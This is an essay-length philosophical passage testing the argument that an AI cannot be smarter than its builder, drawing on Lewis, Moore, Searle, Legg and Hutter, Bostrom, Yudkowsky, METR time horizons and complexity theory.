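For the other programs, a defender can suggest giving the builder a written record of every game, measurement and document. The builder could then repeat the whole calculation. That is correct, but it changes step 3 to the claim that the builder could follow the instructions if someone also supplied everything the program had drawn on.

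The builder might instead collect the data in person, by playing the games and doing the experiments. Unlimited time is not always enough for this, because the rest of the world keeps changing while the builder works. Suppose a program runs a laboratory experiment on living cells and chooses each test based on the last result. If a clerk doing the program's steps by hand needs thousands of years to work out the next test, the cells will die before the clerk finishes.

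## If the builder could follow the steps, could the builder solve the problem?

Suppose the builder has unlimited time and paper, and a full record of the data the program used. The builder could then follow the instructions to the end, so step 3 of the delegation argument is true. Step 4 concludes that the builder could solve the problem. Whether this follows depends on what "could solve" means, and it can mean at least three things.

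A locked safe opens when someone dials the right sequence of three numbers, each from 0 to 99. A visitor who doesn't know the sequence could open it by luck. They could also open it by rote, though trying all million sequences at ten seconds each would take about 116 days without a break. A locksmith might open it by understanding, working out the numbers from how the mechanism moves.

A person could solve a problem on paper *by luck* if some series of actions they are able to take would put the right answer on the page. They could solve it *by rote* if they have a method and could follow it to the end. They could solve it *by understanding* if they could find the answer, and recognise it as correct, through their own grasp of the subject and in the time they have.

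### Why luck is not enough

Anyone who can type could, by luck, type a proof that no mathematician has found. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ possible sequences of a thousand keystrokes on a fifty-key keyboard, and if a proof of that length exists, it is one of them. If this counted as being able to solve the problem, step 4 would be true, but not because of the program, since people without the program could do the same. Everyone would also be able to solve every problem whose answer fits on paper, so no one could rank above anyone else in step 5.

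Philosophers separate luck from ability in several ways. In *Agents' abilities* (2003), Alfred Mele distinguishes a simple ability to do something, an ability to do it intentionally, and a more reliable ability that goes with promising to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in the simple sense but had no control over the result. The typist has no control over producing a proof either, and so could not sensibly promise one.

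Anthony Kenny points out that he can pick a card that is either red or black from a pack, but can't be sure of picking a red one when asked for red, or a black one when asked for black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses this example. Similarly, anybody asked whether a certain 30-digit number is prime can write "yes" or "no", one of which is correct, but most people can't write the correct one on request.

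### What Lewis and Moore say about "can"

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) says that "can happen" means "is compatible with certain facts", and that context determines which facts count. If only facts about the larynx and nervous system count, Lewis can speak Finnish and an ape can't. If his lack of training counts too, he can't speak it either.

Lewis applied this account to a time traveller called Tim, who goes back to 1920 and lies in wait the following year to shoot his grandfather. Tim can kill him, given Tim's rifle, training and clear view of the target, but can't, given that his grandfather died in bed in 1957. Lewis thinks both statements are true and compatible, because each is relative to different facts. He writes that people may use either set of facts but must choose one.

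Whether the builder can solve the problem depends on which facts we count, and the delegation argument makes it easy to leave that open. The builder can solve it if we count only a working hand, unlimited paper and the program on the desk, but not if we also count how much mathematics they understand and how long they will live. A reader may accept step 4 with the first set of facts in mind and then take step 6 to be about the builder as they actually are.

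A defender might accuse the critic of cheating in the way Lewis says fatalists do. Fatalists argue that people can do only what they actually do, and they rely on facts that we don't normally count. If the critic holds fixed that the builder doesn't know the answer, the builder can't write it down on request, but by that standard nobody could ever solve a problem they hadn't already solved. The defender is right that ignorance of the answer shouldn't count, but lack of training should. It is the reason Lewis couldn't work as an interpreter in Helsinki, and a builder who has never learned the mathematics in a model's proof is in the same position.

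Being able to follow the program's instructions is no evidence that the builder could learn the mathematics. The defender can add that a builder with unlimited time could learn it, and that Lewis could have learned Finnish. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about how much people can learn.

Lewis's account can still count lucky success as ability. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes Lewis to mean that the facts must be *logically* compatible with the act. The first of his three counterexamples is someone who never learned Finnish. It is logically possible for this person to speak it, since they might utter all the right sounds by accident. So ability requires more than compatibility with the facts, and an account of it must also address what the person knows.

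The computer scientist Robert Moore supplied that part while trying to get computers to reason about what people need to know before they can act. *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1980) also uses the example of a safe. Any person of normal abilities can physically make the movements that dial the safe's combination and open it. But it would be misleading to say that they could open the safe by dialling the combination if they don't know what it is. They may know that dialling the combination opens the safe without knowing which movements that phrase describes.

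Moore thinks an earlier account by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes misses this. If the combination is 11L-22R-33L, anyone who understands dials can dial 11L-22R-33L, so their account seems to imply that anyone could open the safe.

Under Moore's definition, a person can achieve a goal by a simple action if they know which action it is and know that it will achieve the goal. They can achieve a goal by a long plan without knowing every action in advance, as long as they know what to do first and know that at each later stage they will know what to do next.

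This helps the defender a good deal. "Write down the prime factors of this number" is like "dial the combination of the safe", because a person can understand it without knowing which digits to write. A program replaces it with instructions such as "divide by 3", which leave no doubt about what to do. Moore compares knowing what an action is to having a description that a person can execute as a computer executes a program. The builder with a program has such a description, and the visitor at the safe did not.

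The other half of the definition is harder to meet. The builder of the factoring program knows that the search will succeed, because it must reach at least one of the number's two prime factors. Someone who has trained a theorem-proving model usually doesn't know, before running it, whether it will produce a proof. By Moore's standard, they could follow every instruction and still not count as able to prove the theorem. They learn that the steps lead to a proof only after the machine has produced one.

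Moore's standard may be too strict outside of planning. A cook who tries a new recipe without knowing whether it works could still bake the cake if the recipe is good. On that looser view, the builder only needs a method that works. Delegation then supports the claim that the builder could solve the problem by rote, for the trained model as well as the factoring program, but not the claim that the builder could solve it by understanding it.

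### The operator in the Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself in the Chinese Room, following rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside send in a story in Chinese with some questions about it. Searle's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but if the story is about a man who orders a hamburger, Searle doesn't know that there is a hamburger in it.

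Searle wanted to show that running a program is never enough for understanding, which philosophers still dispute. The narrower question in the delegation argument is whether the operator has solved anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* asks whether a person in a closed room would know how to play chess just by following Turing's written rules for it. The person could pass out slips reading "N-KB3" without knowing that this is a move, or that there is such a game.

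The same entry recounts a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and act as the parts of a computer. For four hours, each student does small calculations on numbers from a neighbour and passes on the results. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Every student followed the instructions correctly, but it would be strange to conclude that any of them could translate Portuguese.

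Many of Searle's critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese: the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the store of symbols. They think Searle gets people to "focus on the wrong agent", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* puts it. But this reply is awkward for a defender of the delegation argument. If the solver is the operator plus the rulebook, then it includes the program, and step 4 is about what the builder and the program can do together. A defender who instead says that the operator has to understand must accept that the operator followed all the steps without solving the problem.

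Searle's answer to his critics might seem to provide what step 4 requires, a solver with no rulebook. He lets the man memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room, so the whole system is in him. A builder who memorised the program in this way would be such a solver.

Searle himself, however, concludes that the man still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Several of his opponents agree about the man but think that something else in his head does understand. David Cole points out that the questions might include "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", and that the Chinese answers wouldn't be Searle's. He thinks they would come from a different person, whose beliefs and memories the program supplies. Some critics hold that the man might understand Chinese even though he denies it. Anyone who argues that the builder could understand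 the problem, and so solve it, merely by running the program needs those critics to be right.

The defender may do better to say that solving a problem doesn't require understanding it. Step 1 assumes that the program solves the problem, and if Searle is right, no program understands anything merely by running. So "solves" in step 1 can't require understanding, and it would be unfair to require more of the builder than of the program. I think this is a good reply, and it makes step 4 true, because the builder could solve the problem by rote, as the program does.

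But if Searle is wrong and programs can understand, the program might solve a problem by understanding it when the builder could solve it only by rote. Step 4 would still be true in the same limited sense, but it would no longer show that the builder and the program are equals. Whether or not Searle is right, a defender who counts rote work as solving in step 4 must also count it in step 5. "Could not solve even given time" must then mean that a person could not get the answer even by following someone else's instructions.

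### Seeing through a telescope

The defender can instead accept that the builder and the program solve the problem together, but argue that the builder still counts as solving it. An astronomer who looks at Neptune through a telescope sees Neptune, although nobody can see it with the naked eye. People don't say that the telescope saw it. In the same way, the defender says, the builder factored the number, using a program. Searle's remark that "our tools are extensions of our purposes" fits this view. He thinks this is why people find it natural to say that an automatic door knows when to open.

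In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) give the defender a more ambitious version. They argue that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking were it inside the head. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers count the turning on the screen as part of the player's thinking.

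Their other main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook where he writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as other people believe things they aren't thinking about. They count what is in the notebook as his beliefs because he uses it constantly, can get at it easily and trusts what he finds there. It may also matter that he accepted each entry when he wrote it down.

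A builder who always carried the factoring program on a laptop, and trusted it, would meet all of these conditions except the last. The builder had never seen the two primes before the program printed them, so it would be hard to claim that the builder already believed they were the factors. But Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary, and it applies to stored beliefs rather than to processes like turning a shape. Other philosophers reject the extended mind. Suppose, though, that the theory is right and the laptop's search is part of the builder's thinking.

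The builder could then solve the problem, but step 6 now means that the program is not smarter than the builder and the program together. This is true of every program, because the pair can always do what the program does by letting it run. Even a program that proved every open conjecture in mathematics wouldn't outdo the pair. People who say that superhuman AI is possible can accept this, because they are comparing the program with a person who doesn't have it.

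Clark and Chalmers don't rule out that comparison. They discuss the "Naked Mind", meaning the abilities a person can bring to any task regardless of the surroundings, and agree that it is "of interest in its own right". They also observe that the combined competence of a person and a tool drops if someone removes the tool. That drop is a fair measure of the tool's contribution. In the factoring case, it is the difference between six days and 16 million years.

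The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on what a person is like internally, from wide abilities, which also depend on the person's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the same distinction. An astronomer with a telescope has the wide ability to see Neptune but not the narrow one, no matter who built the telescope. Likewise, having the program gives the builder a wide ability to solve the problem, and gives the same ability to anyone who buys a copy.

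### Hiring a mathematician

Clark and Chalmers write that, with enough trust and reliance, a person's beliefs might be partly in their secretary, accountant or collaborator. A defender who relies on the extended mind therefore has to consider what happens when the tool is a person.

Say a company director hires a mathematician to prove a theorem, and she proves it. The director knew what to do, which was to hire her, and may have had good reason to expect it to work. By Moore's definition, the director could *obtain* a proof. But if the director told a friend, "I could have proved it myself," the friend would want more evidence than the fact that the director had hired someone who proved it. People don't normally conclude that someone could do a thing themselves just because they could get it done.

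Being able to follow instructions doesn't obviously help the director's case. If someone could write out a complete program for the mathematician's brain, the director could work through it with unlimited paper and finish with the same proof. So could a patient ten-year-old who can do arithmetic. If this showed that the director could have proved the theorem, it would show that the ten-year-old could have too, and neither would differ from the mathematician in the ability the director hired her for.

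The defender will object that the builder wrote the program, whereas the director didn't create the mathematician. This difference may affect who deserves the credit, as in Turing's comparison with a teacher and a pupil. It affects whether the builder could solve the problem only if writing the instructions gives the builder some ability that the director doesn't have.

Sometimes the builder knows how to solve the problem but can't do it in practice. The builder of the factoring program understands why the search must succeed and could explain it to anyone, but lacks only the time to carry it out. This is a little like the retired ski instructor whom philosophers use to argue that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it. The instructor can still teach others to ski but is no longer fit enough to go down the slope. Conversely, the Chinese-room operator can produce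 the answers without knowing how to answer a question in Chinese.

Still, the builder's advantage here comes from understanding the ten lines, not from having written them. A colleague who reads them and sees why they work has the same advantage. If the builder rereads them years later and can no longer follow them, having written them doesn't help.

The builder of a trained model may never have had that understanding. They wrote the learning algorithm and can explain how it changes the weights, but knowing this isn't enough to explain how the finished weights produce a proof. They are more like someone who designed the mathematician's university course, hired the lecturers and set the exams. That person wrote many instructions and may have contributed more to the proof than the company director did, but this doesn't mean they could have proved the theorem themselves.

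## What must "smarter than" mean for superhuman AI to be a contradiction?

The builder could solve by rote whatever the program solves, given unlimited time and paper. A contradiction follows only if step 5 of the delegation argument compares the two on the same terms, allowing unlimited time and paper and counting rote work as solving. On those terms, X is *smarter without limits* than Y if X can solve some problem that Y could not solve even with unlimited time and paper.

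If "smarter" means this, a superhuman AI is a contradiction, leaving aside programs that need fresh data from the world. It would have to be a program whose steps nobody could carry out, and a person can carry out the steps of any program. But the same standard gives strange results when applied to people and computers.

### Einstein and the clerk

Anyone who expects human-level AI has to believe that a program could reproduce Albert Einstein's thinking. A patient clerk who can read instructions and do arithmetic could work through such a program by hand, starting from whatever Einstein had read and seen. The clerk would eventually write down the general theory of relativity without understanding it. By this reasoning, Einstein is no smarter than the clerk, and any two people who can follow rules are equally smart.

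The standard also makes computers equal, because a home computer from 1985 with enough extra storage could run any program that a modern data centre runs. Anyone or anything that can follow every finite list of instructions ties for the top rank, including most adults and all general-purpose computers. The ten-line factoring program ranks lower because it can't play chess.

If "smarter than people" means able to compute functions that a rote worker with pen and paper could not, then probably no machine can be smarter. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues from the Church–Turing thesis and from physics that no machine will ever compute such a function. Fox includes exotic machines, such as one that encodes a question in quantum particles, throws them into a black hole and decodes the radiation that comes out. At best, such a machine could solve a problem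 with fewer resources. Yet the same paper discusses machines "inherently more intelligent than ourselves" and treats them as a serious danger. Fox sees no contradiction because "intelligent" there doesn't mean smarter without limits.

A defender can point out that the builder already has the AI's program, whereas nobody has given the clerk a program for Einstein's brain. So the defender might tighten step 5 so that Y gets unlimited time and paper but may use only the instructions Y already has. Then Einstein can be smarter than the clerk again, while the AI is still no smarter than its builder.

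This repair removes the contradiction, however, because only the builder has the program. An AI that solved problems nobody else could solve would be smarter, by the tightened standard, than everyone who lacks a copy, and most people would call that superhuman. The exception for the builder is also odd. If the builder lost the only copy, the program would become smarter than the builder, and a stranger who found it would become as smart as the program, although neither person would have learned or forgotten any mathematics. The repair also doesn't fully establish that Einstein is smarter than a clerk. A clerk with unlimited time can find any proof by checking every possible string of symbols, so on theorems the clerk still equals every mathematician.

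The defender can also accept that everyone is equally smart. The physicist David Deutsch holds a similar view, though his reason concerns what people can understand rather than what they can do by rote. But then step 6 is true only because of what "smarter" means in it. Someone might forecast that in ten years AI systems will design most new drugs and prove theorems faster than mathematicians can read them. A defender who means "smarter without limits" could accept that forecast or its opposite. Similarly, a walker with unlimited time can reach any town that a train on the same continent can reach, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide whether to build a railway.

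### Putting the limits back

In ordinary life, people compare each other under limits, such as chess clocks and exam time limits. Yampolskiy observes that most IQ tests depend on time, so someone who thought the same thoughts faster would get a higher score. X is *smarter within limits* than Y if X solves more or harder problems than Y with stated time and resources.

Whether the computer outperforms the clerk depends on the time limit. The clerk needs 14 hours to factor a ten-digit number that a computer factors in under a thousandth of a second. Only the computer succeeds if they each have an hour, but both succeed if they each have a day. A defender may complain that a critic can always pick limits that favour the machine. That complaint is fair when the comparison is vague, but the task usually sets the limit. For example, a patient needs a diagnosis this week, and a scientist has one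 career.

Superhuman AI is a contradiction only if there is no time limit on solving a problem. With any finite limit, however long, there are numbers that only a computer can factor in time.

### Legg and Hutter: reward in every environment

The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence leaves out time altogether, so it is the most promising one for a defender. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published it in 2007 and called it universal intelligence. They imagine an agent that interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's score is

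Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's strategy, the rule that determines what it does after any history of observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

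Suppose, for example, that there are only two environments. The simple one takes 2 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/4, and the complex one takes 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, for a total score of about 0.228. Agent B earns 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1.0 in the complex one, but its total is only about 0.156.

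Nobody can calculate a real agent's score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. But the definition clearly sets no time limit, since the environment waits for each action however long the agent takes. Legg and Hutter defended this choice, arguing that people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

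Even so, an AI can score higher than its builder. The formula measures what an agent does, not what it could do by copying a better strategy. A weak chess player who writes a strong chess program will still earn little reward from chess, even with unlimited time for each move. If the player copied the program's moves by hand, their reward would rise to match the program's, but only because they had adopted its strategy. So removing the time limit isn't enough to produce the contradiction. Step 5 also requires crediting people with everything they could do by rote if they had the right instructions, and Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't do that.

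### Bostrom: speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

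People who say that a machine is only faster, not smarter, reject the first of these as a kind of superintelligence. They can do so, but that doesn't rule out the other two. To defend their view, they would have to show that quality also reduces to speed, and they can show this only by giving the slower mind unlimited time and someone else's instructions, as with Einstein and the clerk.

Bostrom comes close to the delegation argument when he separates a mind's direct reach from its indirect reach, which includes whatever the mind could eventually achieve by building something else to do it. Each kind of superintelligence could in time create the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. Bostrom adds that ordinary human intelligence has it as well, if people can eventually build a superintelligence. A defender of the delegation argument can establish little more than that the builder's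 indirect reach is at least as great as the program's, because the builder made the program. In the same book, Bostrom expects machines to surpass people, and the two claims are consistent because surpassing someone is a matter of direct reach.

### Yudkowsky: hitting a small target cheaply

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from the idea that an intelligent agent steers the world towards outcomes that it prefers and that would be very unlikely by chance. As he explains in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), measuring this takes a ranking of the outcomes and a way to count them. If there are N possible outcomes, and n of them are at least as good as the one the agent got, its optimisation power in bits is

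log₂(N / n)

Opening a safe with a million possible sequences, only one of which works, takes about 20 bits. By this count, a locksmith and a visitor who tries every sequence are equal, since both open the safe. Yudkowsky therefore separates power from intelligence, and suggests measuring intelligence as power divided by the resources used. A locksmith who needs an hour achieves 20 bits per hour, while a visitor who needs the full 116 days achieves about 0.007 bits per hour.

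A commenter on the post gives a good reason for the division: if nobody counts the time, trials or resources, the "best" method is usually to search through every possibility. Step 5 has the same fault, since a person with unlimited time could in effect do the same search.

In the same discussion, Legg objected that bits can mislead even as a measure of power, because a tiny target in a huge space may be trivial to hit. Finding the number closest to 0 among the whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 takes about 11 bits. Extending the range to a million in each direction raises this to 21 bits but makes the problem no harder. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing how hard a problem feels from how much power goes into solving it and how much intelligence that takes. This doesn't really answer the objection, since Legg was asking why anyone should consider a simple algorithm a powerful mind for finding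 that 0.

Another commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he would count as equally powerful if he created a powerful AI, which is almost exactly the question at issue in the delegation argument. His remarks about Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov suggest he would say no. The programmers made a fixed effort once, and then could win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to compare their effort with Kasparov's. He compares Kasparov with Deep Blue instead, and the programmers with natural selection, which produced Kasparov.

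He calls Deep Blue the more powerful optimiser of the two players. Whether it was also the more intelligent depends on whether we divide performance by time or by the number of positions examined. Deep Blue did better per second, but Kasparov did far better per position, because Deep Blue examined millions of positions for every one that a human player considers. This is the most defensible form of the "only faster, not smarter" objection, because it identifies something that people did better than the machine. But it applies to Deep Blue in particular, and nothing prevents another program from beating its builder per position as well.

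### METR: tasks measured in human time

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures what existing models can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where "length" means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. A simple way to write the curve is

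p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length t, h is its time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of the 8-hour tasks, 80 percent of the 2-hour tasks and 20 percent of the 32-hour tasks.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. These hours measure how long the tasks take people. According to METR, models usually finish several times faster when they succeed.

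METR also requires the parts of a long task to be connected. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. By this rule, the factoring program's 500 trillion divisions are separate tiny tasks, and doing them all would not give it a long horizon. So the measure largely excludes the mindless repetition that makes "only faster" persuasive.

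Time horizon estimates are less precise than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

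For the delegation argument, the main limitation is that METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so it needs people who can do them. This is already difficult for long tasks, and in January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When no person succeeds, METR has to estimate how long one would take. A problem that no one could ever solve would have no place on the scale, so even a horizon of a million hours could not show that an AI was smarter without limits.

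A model's time horizon can help to show that it is smarter than a person within limits, such as a deadline. If a model and an engineer each have one working day for a task that takes skilled people 27 hours, the model has a fair chance of finishing and the engineer has almost none. If the engineer has a month, the horizon alone doesn't show who would do better. Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with skilled people, and found that the models usually matched or beat them on coding and optimisation tasks.

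| Definition | Does it limit time? | Can a built AI exceed its builder? |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter without limits | No | No, by definition |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | No | Yes, if it earns more reward than the builder actually does |
| Bostrom's speed superintelligence | Yes, since it compares speeds | Yes |
| Bostrom's collective superintelligence | Not explicitly | Yes |
| Bostrom's quality superintelligence | Yes, since it must be at least as fast as a person | Yes |
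| Yudkowsky's efficient optimisation | Yes, since it divides by time or other resources | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | It uses human time as the unit | Yes, against a deadline, on tasks that people can do |

### Kelly: no single scale

All these definitions assume that minds can be ranked. Kevin Kelly denies this in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. But nobody thinks either is smarter than people in general.

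Legg and Hutter's formula gives some support to Kelly's view, because the single number it produces depends on the weights chosen for the environments. With the weights above, agent A scores higher than agent B. If both environments counted equally, A would score 1.0 and B would score 1.5. METR also finds that the same models have very different horizons in different fields.

If Kelly is right that "smarter than" is meaningless, people should instead ask what an AI and its builder are each better at. Kelly's view doesn't help the delegation argument, because step 6 uses that phrase. If a defender restates the argument for one ability at a time, it fails in every case where the program beats its builder under the limits that apply, as Kelly's calculator does.

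Having many dimensions of intelligence doesn't prevent one mind from being better than another on all of them, either. Kelly also argues that engineers always face trade-offs and can't optimise everything at once. This may well be true of any single design with fixed resources. But a person's brain also has fixed resources, about 20 watts and the space inside a skull, and a data centre has far more power and space. People can find out how much trade-offs limit machines by building them, but those limits have nothing to do with whether the builder could follow the instructions.

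### Klainerman: judgment and new concepts

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became far better at both than the people who built it. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman asks whether that makes it more intelligent than they are, and argues that solving problems is only part of intelligence. He thinks standard IQ tests don't adequately measure how well people choose worthwhile goals or judge when to persist and when to give up. Above all, he thinks, they don't measure the ability to question the terms of a problem and invent new concepts.

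Klainerman's best example comes from algebra. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula like the quadratic formula exists for equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, by connecting the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Abel had already settled the question, but Galois's theory transformed algebra. Klainerman doubts that training could produce a step like Galois's, because training pushes a system towards an objective that people supply, and it is hard to say what objective would have led anyone to calculus or genetics.

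Some evidence supports him. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November 2026 tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgment, and neither has an answer that a computer can check. But these results cover one year's models on a handful of tasks, and models have also been improving on tasks that are hard to score.

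If Klainerman is right, AlphaZero's engineers are more intelligent than AlphaZero overall, and an AI could solve every listed problem in mathematics and still lack something that good mathematicians have. That would matter a great deal for forecasts about AI, but it wouldn't make superhuman AI a contradiction, and Klainerman doesn't say it would. He grants that AlphaZero far surpasses its engineers at chess and expects machines to outperform people on more and more of the traditional tests of intelligence, both of which the delegation argument would rule out if it worked.

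His examples also raise a problem for step 5, which implies that Galois was no smarter than a clerk with a program for Galois's brain. Klainerman would reply that no such program could exist, because he doesn't think that taste, imagination and the other sources of creativity reduce to algorithms. In that case Galois could do something that no computer, and no clerk following rules, could match. People would then be smarter than machines even without limits. But the reason would be how human minds work, and it would apply equally to a machine that arose by accident, without a builder.

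## How can someone write a program whose answers they do not know?

A weak chess player can write a program that plays strong chess. This seems odd if the program contains only what the player put into it. *Building Something Smarter* (Yudkowsky, 2008) first describes a program that plays back moves its author has recorded, one good move for each position. The author would need to record far too many moves, since nobody knows which positions will come up. Even with a complete set, the program would play no better than the author, who chose every move.

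An author who wants a program to play a game better than they do has to write a search for winning moves. Yudkowsky argues that the author can then no longer predict which move the program will make, because anyone who could predict every move could play at least as well as the program. The author can still predict that the move will be good by some standard written into the program. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this to natural selection, where biologists can't predict the exact form of the next organism they will find.

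His colleague Marcello Herreshoff went further, saying that people only run a program when they know something important about its output but not the output itself. This isn't always true, since someone might run a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 100 just to get a neat printed copy. But it fits the factoring program well, because its builder knew what would count as an answer without knowing the answer.

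Someone can write such a program using a method called generate and test. The program produces many candidate answers and keeps those that pass a check, so the builder needs a way to produce candidates and a test for a good answer. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Having a test resolves this puzzle for the builder, because a person can know what would count as an answer before anyone has found one.

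### A search through 594 positions

In a small chess puzzle, White has a king on c6 and a rook on h7, Black has only a king, on a8, and White must force checkmate in two moves. (Letters count columns from the left and numbers count rows from White's side. Checkmate is an attack on the king that no legal move can stop.) The builder writes down how the pieces move, a test for checkmate and a rule for choosing moves. The program then does the following.

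1. It lists White's legal first moves. There are 21, of which 14 are rook moves and 7 are king moves.
2. For each first move it lists Black's legal replies, 29 in all.
3. For each reply it lists White's legal second moves, 544 in all, and tests the position that each one leads to. Checkmate scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
4. It works backwards. White picks the second move, so each of Black's replies gets the highest score that White can reach after it. Black picks the reply, so each first move gets the lowest score among Black's replies.
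5. It plays the first move with the highest score.

Five of the 21 candidates show how the scores come out.

| White's first move | Black's legal replies | Second moves tested | Checkmates found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to h8, giving check | King to a7 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook to h1 | King to a7 or b8 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook to b7 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King to d7 | King to a7, b7 or b8 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
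| King to b6 | King to b8 | 19 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the rook to b7 is a blunder because it leaves Black with no legal move but doesn't attack the king, which makes the game a draw. The other 16 first moves also score 0. Only one of the 594 positions the program examines is checkmate. White reaches it by moving the king to b6 and then, after Black's only reply, the rook to h8. A good player sees this at once, but a builder who missed the mate could have written the same program, because the code doesn't refer to b6.

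Most positions in a real game are too far from checkmate for this to work. With about 35 legal moves on each side, looking ahead one more move by each player multiplies the number of positions by about 1,200. The program therefore has to stop early and apply a rougher test, such as counting the pieces or adding up Samuel's weighted factors. Even if that test is no better than a beginner's judgment, the program can still beat the beginner. A beginner who knows that a queen is worth more than a rook may not notice that they will lose the queen in four moves. The program applies the same knowledge to thousands of positions four moves ahead, most of which the beginner never imagines.

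### Checking and finding

Generate and test is most useful for problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Complexity theorists describe these problems with two classes of yes-or-no question. **P** contains the questions that some method can answer in polynomial time, which theorists count as efficient. **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a method can check in polynomial time.

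Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300 users.

Factoring works the same way if we phrase it as a yes-or-no question, such as whether 9797 has a factor between 2 and 99. The evidence for "yes" is 97, which one division confirms. The clerk who needs 16 million years to find the two factors of a 30-digit number can check them in about four minutes.

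Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker that can answer the question on its own can ignore the evidence. Whether NP contains any other questions is the P versus NP problem, which is still open. Theorists have proved that thousands of problems in NP, including the one about the 300 friends, are NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial method for any one of them would give a polynomial method for everything in NP. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but most computer scientists believe that none does, according to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

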